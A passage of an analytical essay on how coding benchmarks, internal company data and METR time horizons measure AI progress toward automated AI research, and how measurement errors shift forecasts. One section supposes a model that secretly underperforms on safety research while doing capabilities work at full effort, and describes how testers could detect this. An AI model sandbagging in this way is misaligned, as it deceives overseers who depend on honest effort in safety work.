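| METR, first trial | time per task | 19% longer with AI | later tools, the value of the work |
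| METR, second trial | time per task | 18% and 4% shorter, both uncertain | people and tasks that depend most on AI |
| He and colleagues | pull requests per developer | doubled, with no rise in the share of reverts | the value of each change, hidden faults |
| Demirer and colleagues | commits and releases | up 180% and 30% | internal software, quality |

The age of the code might explain some of the disagreement. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI's benefits are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code. The company's results fit this idea, since it gained much more in its newer repositories. METR's second trial does not support it. The new participants worked on a wider mix of projects, including newer and less mature ones, but seemed to save less time than the returning developers. That difference could be due to chance.

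Another reason is that the developers in the field studies could choose which tasks to give the AI, reject a bad start, explain what was wrong and finish the work themselves. This makes AI more useful than you would expect from its score on a single attempt, but it also takes time, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

An agent could save a developer time or slow them down with the same benchmark score, depending on how long its work takes to check and fix. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and a third of an agent's first attempts are good enough to merge. If the developer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt and redoes the other two-thirds by hand, the average is 15 + ⅔ × 60, or 55 minutes, which saves 5 minutes. If checking takes 25 minutes because the code is hard to follow, the average rises to 65 minutes, longer than doing the task by hand. If checking takes 15 minutes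 and ten more minutes of feedback on each failed attempt makes half of them good enough to merge, the average falls to about 42 minutes.

Even Harvest, the benchmark that Meta built from its engineers' real requests, grades a single attempt with tests. A company could learn more from its private tasks by having an engineer give the agent one or two rounds of feedback after its first patch, then recording the final verdict and how many minutes the engineer spent.

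## Results on AI developers' own research work

AI developers already have records of this kind for their own code. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, and the company's logs record which tasks the agents finished and when a person had to step in. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on such work in 2026. These figures are more relevant to whether AI can automate AI research than results from a web shop or an invoice service, but outsiders can check very little of them.

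### Private code that the developer's own models may know

Building a better model requires code that spreads training over thousands of chips, code for experiments, and internal tools that launch training runs and monitor them for faults. Developers keep most of this code secret from rivals, so benchmarks made from public repositories don't include it.

However, the code may be familiar to the developer's own models. A developer can train a model on its repositories, write guides to its conventions, and make its tools easier for agents to use. This can help a lot, as it did for the small IBM model that Finkler and colleagues trained on a company's repository. A new experiment will still be a new task with a new solution, but the repository may be as familiar to the model as Django is. A model's drop in score on a startup's code is therefore a poor guide to its drop on its own developer's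 code.

Mistakes in research code also often do little harm. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, researchers usually run experiments in fairly small, self-contained projects that both they and the agents can understand, and low reliability often isn't catastrophic. If an agent's plotting script crashes, a researcher loses an hour, whereas a company has a legal problem if its invoice service files test sales with the tax authorities. But some of an AI developer's code needs to be much more reliable, because an unnoticed bug in a training system can waste weeks of computing.

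### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. The table shows the main results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Tasks | Period in 2026 | Completed without human help (%) |
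|---|---|---|
| two to four hours of human work | March | 23 |
| two to four hours of human work | October | 46 |
| four to eight hours of human work | March | 13 |
| four to eight hours of human work | October | 35 |
| monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79 |
| writing code that serves models to users | August 1 to October 18 | 25 |

By September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about 50 points above the October figure for two-to-four-hour tasks. Exposure probably explains little of that difference. About nine in ten SWE-bench Verified tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, and their descriptions are usually more complete than a message to an assistant.

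OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The tasks came from the research organization's everyday use of agents. An AI classifier looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Both success and time were estimates. The November comparison used an updated version of the method.

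The September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 70 out of 100 tasks, and the agents completed 32 of those 70. The published success rate would be 46%, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The outcome of open-ended work, such as interpreting a surprising result, is probably uncertain more often than that of a bug fix. If agents are worse at open-ended work, leaving out the uncertain tasks raises the published success rate.

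Counting only tasks completed without help understates how useful an agent is, because an agent that needs one correction may still save a researcher most of a day. In the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The agents also had far more resources than most benchmarks allow. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while Scale capped each attempt at $2 in its launch runs of SWE-Bench Pro. Running agents with few limits is a sensible way to measure what they can do for a company that can afford it, but a company with an ordinary budget might not see the same success rates, even on similar code.

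### What researchers choose to hand over

OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks, and they had good reason to pick ones that suit an agent. Researchers who know that agents write poor serving code will write the difficult parts themselves and ask an agent to watch a training run. The 46% therefore applies only to the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated in October.

The agents' success rate can also rise because researchers delegate easier tasks. Suppose that in both March and October, agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If routine tasks make up 26% of the delegated work in March and 72% in October, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign.

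The mix of tasks could equally have become harder. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found the same tendency among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If people give agents harder work as they come to trust them, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem, since some three-hour tasks are much harder than others. The agents have very probably improved, but the doubling is not a good measure of how much.

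The success rate also leaves out the work that researchers still do themselves. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. High-level planning made up very little of that output. *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (The News International, 2026) reports that the largest increases between late January and early August were in research and infrastructure code (198,200 tokens per researcher per day) and in technical help and review (158,800). Token counts are a poor measure of importance, because a decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence and save months of work.

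If researchers give agents 40% of their tasks, for example, and the agents complete 46% of those without help, the agents do about 18% of all the tasks alone. The remaining 82% may include most of the decisions that determine whether the research succeeds.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that, in interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released only weeks later. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's first productivity trial, developers expected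 AI to save them time but took longer with it.

### The same task for everyone

A tester can avoid the problem of delegation by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human work to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

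Because the models were assigned at random, the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about what to delegate. But it covers only one task, with a single number to improve, which suits an agent because it can try a change, time the script and try again. The speedup is also relative to another AI model, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. And the measured time included only active human work. If a project spends most of its time waiting for training runs, halving the human hours may barely shorten it.

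Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work instead, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The evaluators picked the tasks, so this score isn't limited to work that people already trusted to an agent. It also isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because its rubric gives credit for parts of a task. A model could score 65% on every task without finishing any of them to the standard of Epoch's staff. In another Epoch AI report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gives an early answer of "No", based on a test called InnovationEval.

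### Anthropic's figures and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development work its model Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so one 40-hour project counts as much as 20 two-hour fixes.

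Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is a share of its research work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks only. Anthropic also counts tasks where a person supervised Claude, whereas OpenAI counts only those that agents completed without help. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind Anthropic's index. If Claude tends to overrate work that looks like its own, the index is too high, and the error could grow as Claude does more of the work.

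METR, which had inside access to Anthropic's evidence, found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, so more computing power or better ideas from people could also have contributed. Progress on well-defined tasks also may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

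Readers can't judge most of the evidence for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Giving an outside reviewer access partly addresses the secrecy of private benchmarks, since someone independent has at least seen the data.

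METR had been more critical of an earlier case, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which discussed the danger of AI automating research. The report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence from internal suites of research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also objected that the argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

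The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks, also reported a survey with a small sample. Four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. With so few respondents, the share among similar staff could be anywhere from about 9% to 45%. Staff also estimated that the model had made them roughly four times as productive, but Anthropic urged caution about that figure.

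Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR has discussed what this implies for research speed in a post, though others at METR dispute its assumptions and conclusion. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's week, other work takes the other half, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of both. If AI makes coding instant, the researcher can spend the whole week on the other work and run twice as many experiments, with twice as much code. Code can never grow more than twofold under these assumptions, so an eightfold increase means at least one of the assumptions is wrong. For instance, researchers may be writing more code for each experiment, or trying ideas that weren't worth coding before. Some of that extra code is surely useful, but the increase doesn't mean that staff did eight times as much research.

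### Predicting OpenAI's code

OpenAI has also used its private code to test how well models predict text, without giving them any tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that developers should track how well their base models do this. A base model has finished pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, but hasn't yet had the further training that makes it a useful assistant or agent.

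The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester shows the model the text so far, looks up the probability it gave to the token that really comes next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Log-perplexity is the average over all the tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

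A lower log-perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

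Using unpublished code guards against memorization. A model that has seen a Django file many times can predict it almost perfectly without understanding it, so its log-perplexity on that file would be misleadingly low. A model can't have learned OpenAI's private code from the internet, and OpenAI kept the test sample out of training. But a model could still learn from closely related code, as happened in the study by Finkler and colleagues. The sample might also include code written by earlier OpenAI models, which later models could predict unusually well.

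Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the log-perplexity values that OpenAI published for 13 models. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The exact ratio is uncertain because the second line is based on only a few models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could be another problem. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-token file is 900, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If a new method divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, the log-perplexity rises to 1.00, so the model appears worse although it predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates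 progress after GPT-4, and the true acceleration in 2026 is less than sevenfold. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the coding company Magic, reports loss in bits per byte for the company's own tests on private repositories. This measure divides the total loss by the file's length in bytes, so the result doesn't depend on how a model splits the text into tokens.

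A model can get better at predicting code without completing more tasks, partly because most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Take three tokens from the hotel function that counts nights. The first two finish a variable name and close a bracket, and the third determines whether the function subtracts full dates or day-of-the-year numbers. A model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20% has a log-perplexity of 0.74. A second model that gives them 95%, 90% and 20% has a much better log-perplexity of 0.59, but it is no more likely to choose the token that fixes the bug.

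A developer can also lower a model's loss on code by putting more code in the training data. That may well make the model better at programming, but its knowledge of other subjects could then be weaker than that of another model with the same loss on code.

Log-perplexity also misses everything that happens after pretraining. A model can't lower it by reasoning step by step, and it doesn't reflect how well an agent uses tools. Mowshowitz points out that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI's best SWE-bench Verified score rose from about 22% to 80%. Exposure and better harnesses contributed to that rise but can't plausibly account for most of it. Someone who tracked only log-perplexity on OpenAI's code from 2023 to 2025 would therefore have missed most of the progress in coding agents.

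The faster fall in loss in 2026 is good evidence that pretraining has improved, and memorized benchmark solutions can't explain it. But it doesn't show which tasks the models can now do. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. But nobody has a tested rule for predicting abilities from loss, and as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

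### How the purpose of the work could change the score

An agent's results could also depend on what it believes the work is for. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about some safety research, such as teaching another model to evade its monitors, and puts less effort into it without telling anyone. On coding tasks of equal difficulty, it might complete 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose is to make models more capable, but only 10% when it is safety research.

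This would look like a lack of skill to someone who saw only the results on safety research. A tester could detect it by giving the model the same tasks with different stated purposes.

A single score for research ability would hide the difference between safety and capabilities research. An average over equal numbers of both kinds of task would be 13%, too high for safety and too low for capabilities. The average would also change with the mix of work. Contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026. If researchers gave more of that work to a model with such doubts, its overall success rate could fall even though its coding ability had not changed.

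## How benchmark errors carry into forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters want to know when AI will be able to do AI developers' research and how much faster progress will be after that. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published on their own research cover less than a year, so forecasters have mostly extrapolated from benchmarks, which go back much further. An error in a benchmark can therefore shift the date they forecast. How far it shifts depends on the size of the error and whether it is growing.

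### From a score to a date

The reasoning from benchmarks to faster progress has four steps.

| From | To | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| benchmark results | a time horizon | exposure, faulty tests, rough estimates of how long people need |
| a time horizon | ability on real research tasks | real tasks are vaguer, need more context and are harder to grade |
| ability on research tasks | automated research | researchers keep the work that agents do badly, such as choosing what to study |
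| automated research | faster progress | experiments still need computing power and time |

An error in the first step carries into all the others unless forecasters correct it. They can do so with evidence from later steps, such as how much AI speeds up a developer's staff, but that evidence also has errors.

### Where public coding scores enter

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro have less influence on current forecasts than one might expect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists three sources for the tasks behind its chart: RE-Bench (machine learning research), HCAST (software, machine learning and cybersecurity), and a set of short software tasks. None of the tasks come from SWE-bench, so memorizing a Django fix from SWE-bench can't lengthen a model's time horizon. METR also keeps some tasks private. But its tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them,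 so the chart may still overstate how well models do on ordinary work.

SWE-bench mattered more directly to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In a comment on the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), Aaron Staley pointed out that the scenario required a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. Exposure can't explain the shortfall, since it would have raised the score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

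Forecasts also use benchmarks through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The AI Futures Project uses it to measure progress, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. An inflated score on one benchmark has only a small effect on an index like this, but training that raises scores on many benchmarks without improving performance on other work would distort it.

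Developers also now rely less on public benchmarks to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI once counted SWE-bench toward a risk level, whereas Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal evidence, according to METR. Broken tests may make scores too low and lead a developer to add safeguards too late. This is usually more dangerous than adding them too early, which may happen when exposure inflates scores.

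### METR's time horizon in late 2026

To calculate a time horizon, METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. tdo gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies *b* is about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed on about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

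Time horizons have grown faster than some close observers expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon then, at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

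The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That 12-fold range is 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. The older task suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. The new suite adds longer tasks, which should reduce the uncertainty.

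Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

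### A constant error delays a milestone

Suppose a model's measured horizon is *k* times longer than its true horizon on private work. If the measured horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

true horizon = (*H*/*k*) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

To make up for the factor *k*, the horizon has to double another log₂(*k*) times, so a milestone arrives late by

delay = *d* × log₂(*k*)

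If the horizon doubles every 5 months and is really a quarter as long as measured, the delay is two doublings, or 10 months. Faster growth shortens the delay.

| Measured horizon is too long by a factor of | Delay if it doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 33 | 18 months | 25 months |

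If the trend continues, even a tenfold error in measured time horizons shifts the forecast by only a year or so. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on SWE-bench Verified was 50 minutes when its patches had to pass tests, but 8 minutes when maintainers had to find them acceptable. That drop, by a factor of about 6, corresponds to a delay of 9 to 13 months. But Fithian found that difficulty barely changes across much of the range from 8 to 50 minutes, so a fairly small loss of ability could have caused the drop.

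The delay is also shorter if growth speeds up. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the seventh and eighth doublings together take about 5 months. For a milestone that seemed six doublings away, a fourfold error adds those two doublings, so the delay would be about 5 months instead of the 10 months it would be at a constant doubling time.

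Forecasters may already have allowed for such an error. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If a forecaster requires a horizon of a year instead of a month because real work is messier than METR's tasks, the forecast already includes a 12-fold correction, and adding the delay from the table would count the same problem twice.

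### A growing error slows the trend

If the error itself doubles every *D* months, the true horizon grows more slowly than the measured one:

true doubling time = 1 / (1/*d* − 1/*D*)

If the measured horizon doubles every 5 months and the error doubles every 20 months, the true horizon doubles every 1/(1/5 − 1/20) months, or about 6.7 months. If the error doubles as fast as the measured horizon, the true horizon doesn't grow.

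For a distant milestone, a growing error matters more than a large constant one.

| Doublings needed | No error | Constant fourfold error | No error at first, doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 25 months | 20 months |
| 6 | 30 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| 12 | 60 months | 70 months | 80 months |

OpenAI's figures on its own research allow a rough check of whether the error is growing. Fitting METR's curve to the agents' success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of 5 months. If METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months over the same period, the ratio of METR's horizon to OpenAI's doubled about every 13 months.

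This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If the March success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 26% instead of 23%, the doubling time would be 8 months instead of 5. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. The gap may therefore be growing, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

METR's current time horizon of about 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, which corresponds to a delay of 15 months at the current pace. Much of that ratio may not come from benchmark errors, because a researcher's message to an agent can leave out information that METR's task descriptions include.

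*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds much larger ratios. Horizons predicted from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The ratios at 80% success are probably too large. Naam converted ECI scores into METR horizons instead of using direct measurements. Tasks that nobody could complete as requested also matter more when the required success rate is higher. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even a very good agent might reach 80% only on tasks that take minutes.

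### How far private code lags behind on SWE-Bench Pro

Another measure of the gap in time is the delay between a score's first appearance on SWE-Bench Pro's public set and the first matching score on the commercial set. In Scale's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to reach about 52% on the public set, and Muse Spark 1.1 was the first to do so on the commercial set, apparently with the same harness.

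Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Muse Spark 1.1's release date is harder to establish, but Scale must have added the model in June or July, four to six months later, because GPT-5.4 still led the public leaderboard on June 9, according to Morph, and the leaderboards have not changed since July. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown by a factor of 2 to 3 in that time.

Other score levels give quite different lags.

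| Score | First on the public set | First on the commercial set | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 43% | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 9 months |
| about 46% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 months |
| about 52% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, June or July 2026 | 4 to 6 months |

The first two rows compare different harnesses. The 9-month lag is probably an overestimate, because Scale seems not to have rerun older models on the commercial set after raising its work limits.

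The 52% row is cleaner, but it rests on only two scores. Muse Spark 1.1's commercial score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and the best commercial score was rising by only about a point a month, so the true lag could easily be several months shorter or longer. Scale also tests only some models, and it lists no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and which might have reached 52% on the commercial set sooner.

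These lags can't show whether the gap is growing. With the example values of 5 and 20 months, the lag would grow by about four months for every year of progress on the benchmark. Detecting that growth would take several comparisons that use the same harness and either span years or have much smaller margins of error.

The lag also reflects any differences between the two sets other than exposure. If the startups' code is harder, the lag is a reasonable guide to when models will handle code like theirs, but a poor guide to when they will handle a developer's research code, which the developer's own models may have been trained on.

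### Errors that make AI look weaker

Several errors make AI look less capable than it is, so correcting only for exposure would make forecasts too late.

Broken tasks limit how high a model can score. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, a model that succeeds on half of all tasks is succeeding on 62.5% of the sound ones. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, its true horizon would be nearly twice the measured one, and a forecast based on the measured horizon would be about three months late. The effect grows as models improve, because a rising share of their failures comes from broken tasks. METR checks its tasks and its agents' runs by hand, so its share of broken tasks is probably much lower than the 30% OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro.

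METR's chart also covers only public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it, according to the AI Futures Project. When METR added an early version to its chart on May 8, Anthropic had been using the model for two and a half months, which is more than half of the horizon's doubling time.

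A developer can also give its models better harnesses, more computing power and training on its own code. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for each model, and limits how many tokens the model can use. An AI company that spends thousands of dollars a day on each researcher's agents may get better results, particularly on long tasks where an agent can try many approaches.

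METR's human times introduce error in the opposite direction. The people it pays to do the tasks are skilled but new to the code, so METR thinks they probably take longer than experts who know the work would. A model with an eight-hour horizon might only be able to do tasks that take a company's own engineer three or four hours.

### Messy tasks and tasks that need judgment

Since introducing the time horizon, METR has looked for signs that its tasks are too tidy. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as missing information or mistakes that can't be undone. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but their success rates did not clearly rise more slowly on those tasks than on tidier ones, which is evidence that the error is constant rather than growing. However, no task had more than half of the 16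 kinds of messiness, whereas real research often would.

The November 2026 update tested judgment more directly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and METR's staff may have high standards for work they do themselves. But designing evaluations is part of AI research, and a model that finishes a week of well-specified programming evidently can't yet do that part well.

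Epoch AI found similar results on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Kruer's (2026) explanation, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, is that developers can train a model to do almost any task with a clear measure of success, but models generalize poorly beyond tasks close to those they trained on. For other tasks, someone has to specify exactly what counts as success, or the model will satisfy the literal request without doing the job. Writing that specification can take more work than doing the task. Kruer notes that in processor design, engineers who specify and check a chip outnumber those who design it by about three to one. Theorems are the easiest case because a theorem's statement is already an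 exact specification.

Kruer explains why success in mathematics may not carry over to a vague request at work. The argument fits OpenAI's figures less well, because agents there complete many more of researchers' everyday requests than they did in March, even though the researchers don't write formal specifications for them. Kruer also points out that companies still employ engineers who would score far below the models on benchmarks. That is weak evidence about the models, because those engineers also do work that benchmarks leave out, and companies change their staffing slowly.

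### Why some forecasters expect automation in 2027

The AI Futures Project has tried to reduce its dependence on time horizons. It originally used them to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 it added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their engineers' coding.

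The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that the current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that replacing the engineers requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the engineers would be replaceable around May 2028.

Memorized benchmark solutions can't affect this calculation, but errors in uplift have the same effect as errors in a time horizon. If AI speeds up coding by a factor of only 1.2, uplift minus 1 is a fifth of Kokotajlo's estimate, and the milestone arrives 5 × log₂(5), or about 12, months later. Staff surveys may well exaggerate uplift. The AI Futures Project argues that a constant exaggeration wouldn't change the growth rate, which in Anthropic's surveys was more than three doublings in seven months.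 But that rate compares a median of 1.25 among heavy users of Claude Code with an average of 4 from a later survey about another model.

The three methods gave similar dates, which is some reason for confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

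The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to the summary of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

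Benchmark errors can still affect this forecast, because METR's most concrete figure, a 1.9-fold acceleration, comes from AECI scores (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). If a fifth of the gains since October 2025 came from training that helps on the benchmarks but not on other work, and none of the earlier gains did, the true acceleration would be about 1.5-fold. If a fifth of the earlier gains also came from such training, the acceleration would still be 1.9-fold, so this kind of error inflates the figure only if its share of the gains has grown.

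METR also used evidence other than the AECI, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from judging much of it. Lifland and colleagues tried several other extrapolations, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Some use Anthropic's own surveys and estimates of how much research it has automated, so the extrapolations aren't fully independent of one another.

Automated research also might not lead to rapid further progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats automation and acceleration as separate questions. It describes a feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labor, which increases total research effort and leads to better AI. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that full automation is much closer, but they were weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit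 it. The roughly twofold speedup so far rules out only the strictest version of that limit.

### Why others expect slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also consider advanced AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning could produce such a chasm, since it works best where a program can grade the result. In the formulas above, this chasm is an error that grows, so the benchmark trend would overstate how fast AI is improving at the rest of research.

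The evidence for a growing gap is suggestive but thin. Naam's comparison covers only four months, and the estimate from OpenAI's figures changes a lot with small changes in the data. METR's new judgment tasks show a gap but are too new to show whether it is widening. METR's early work on messy tasks found no clear slowdown, which is evidence against a growing gap.

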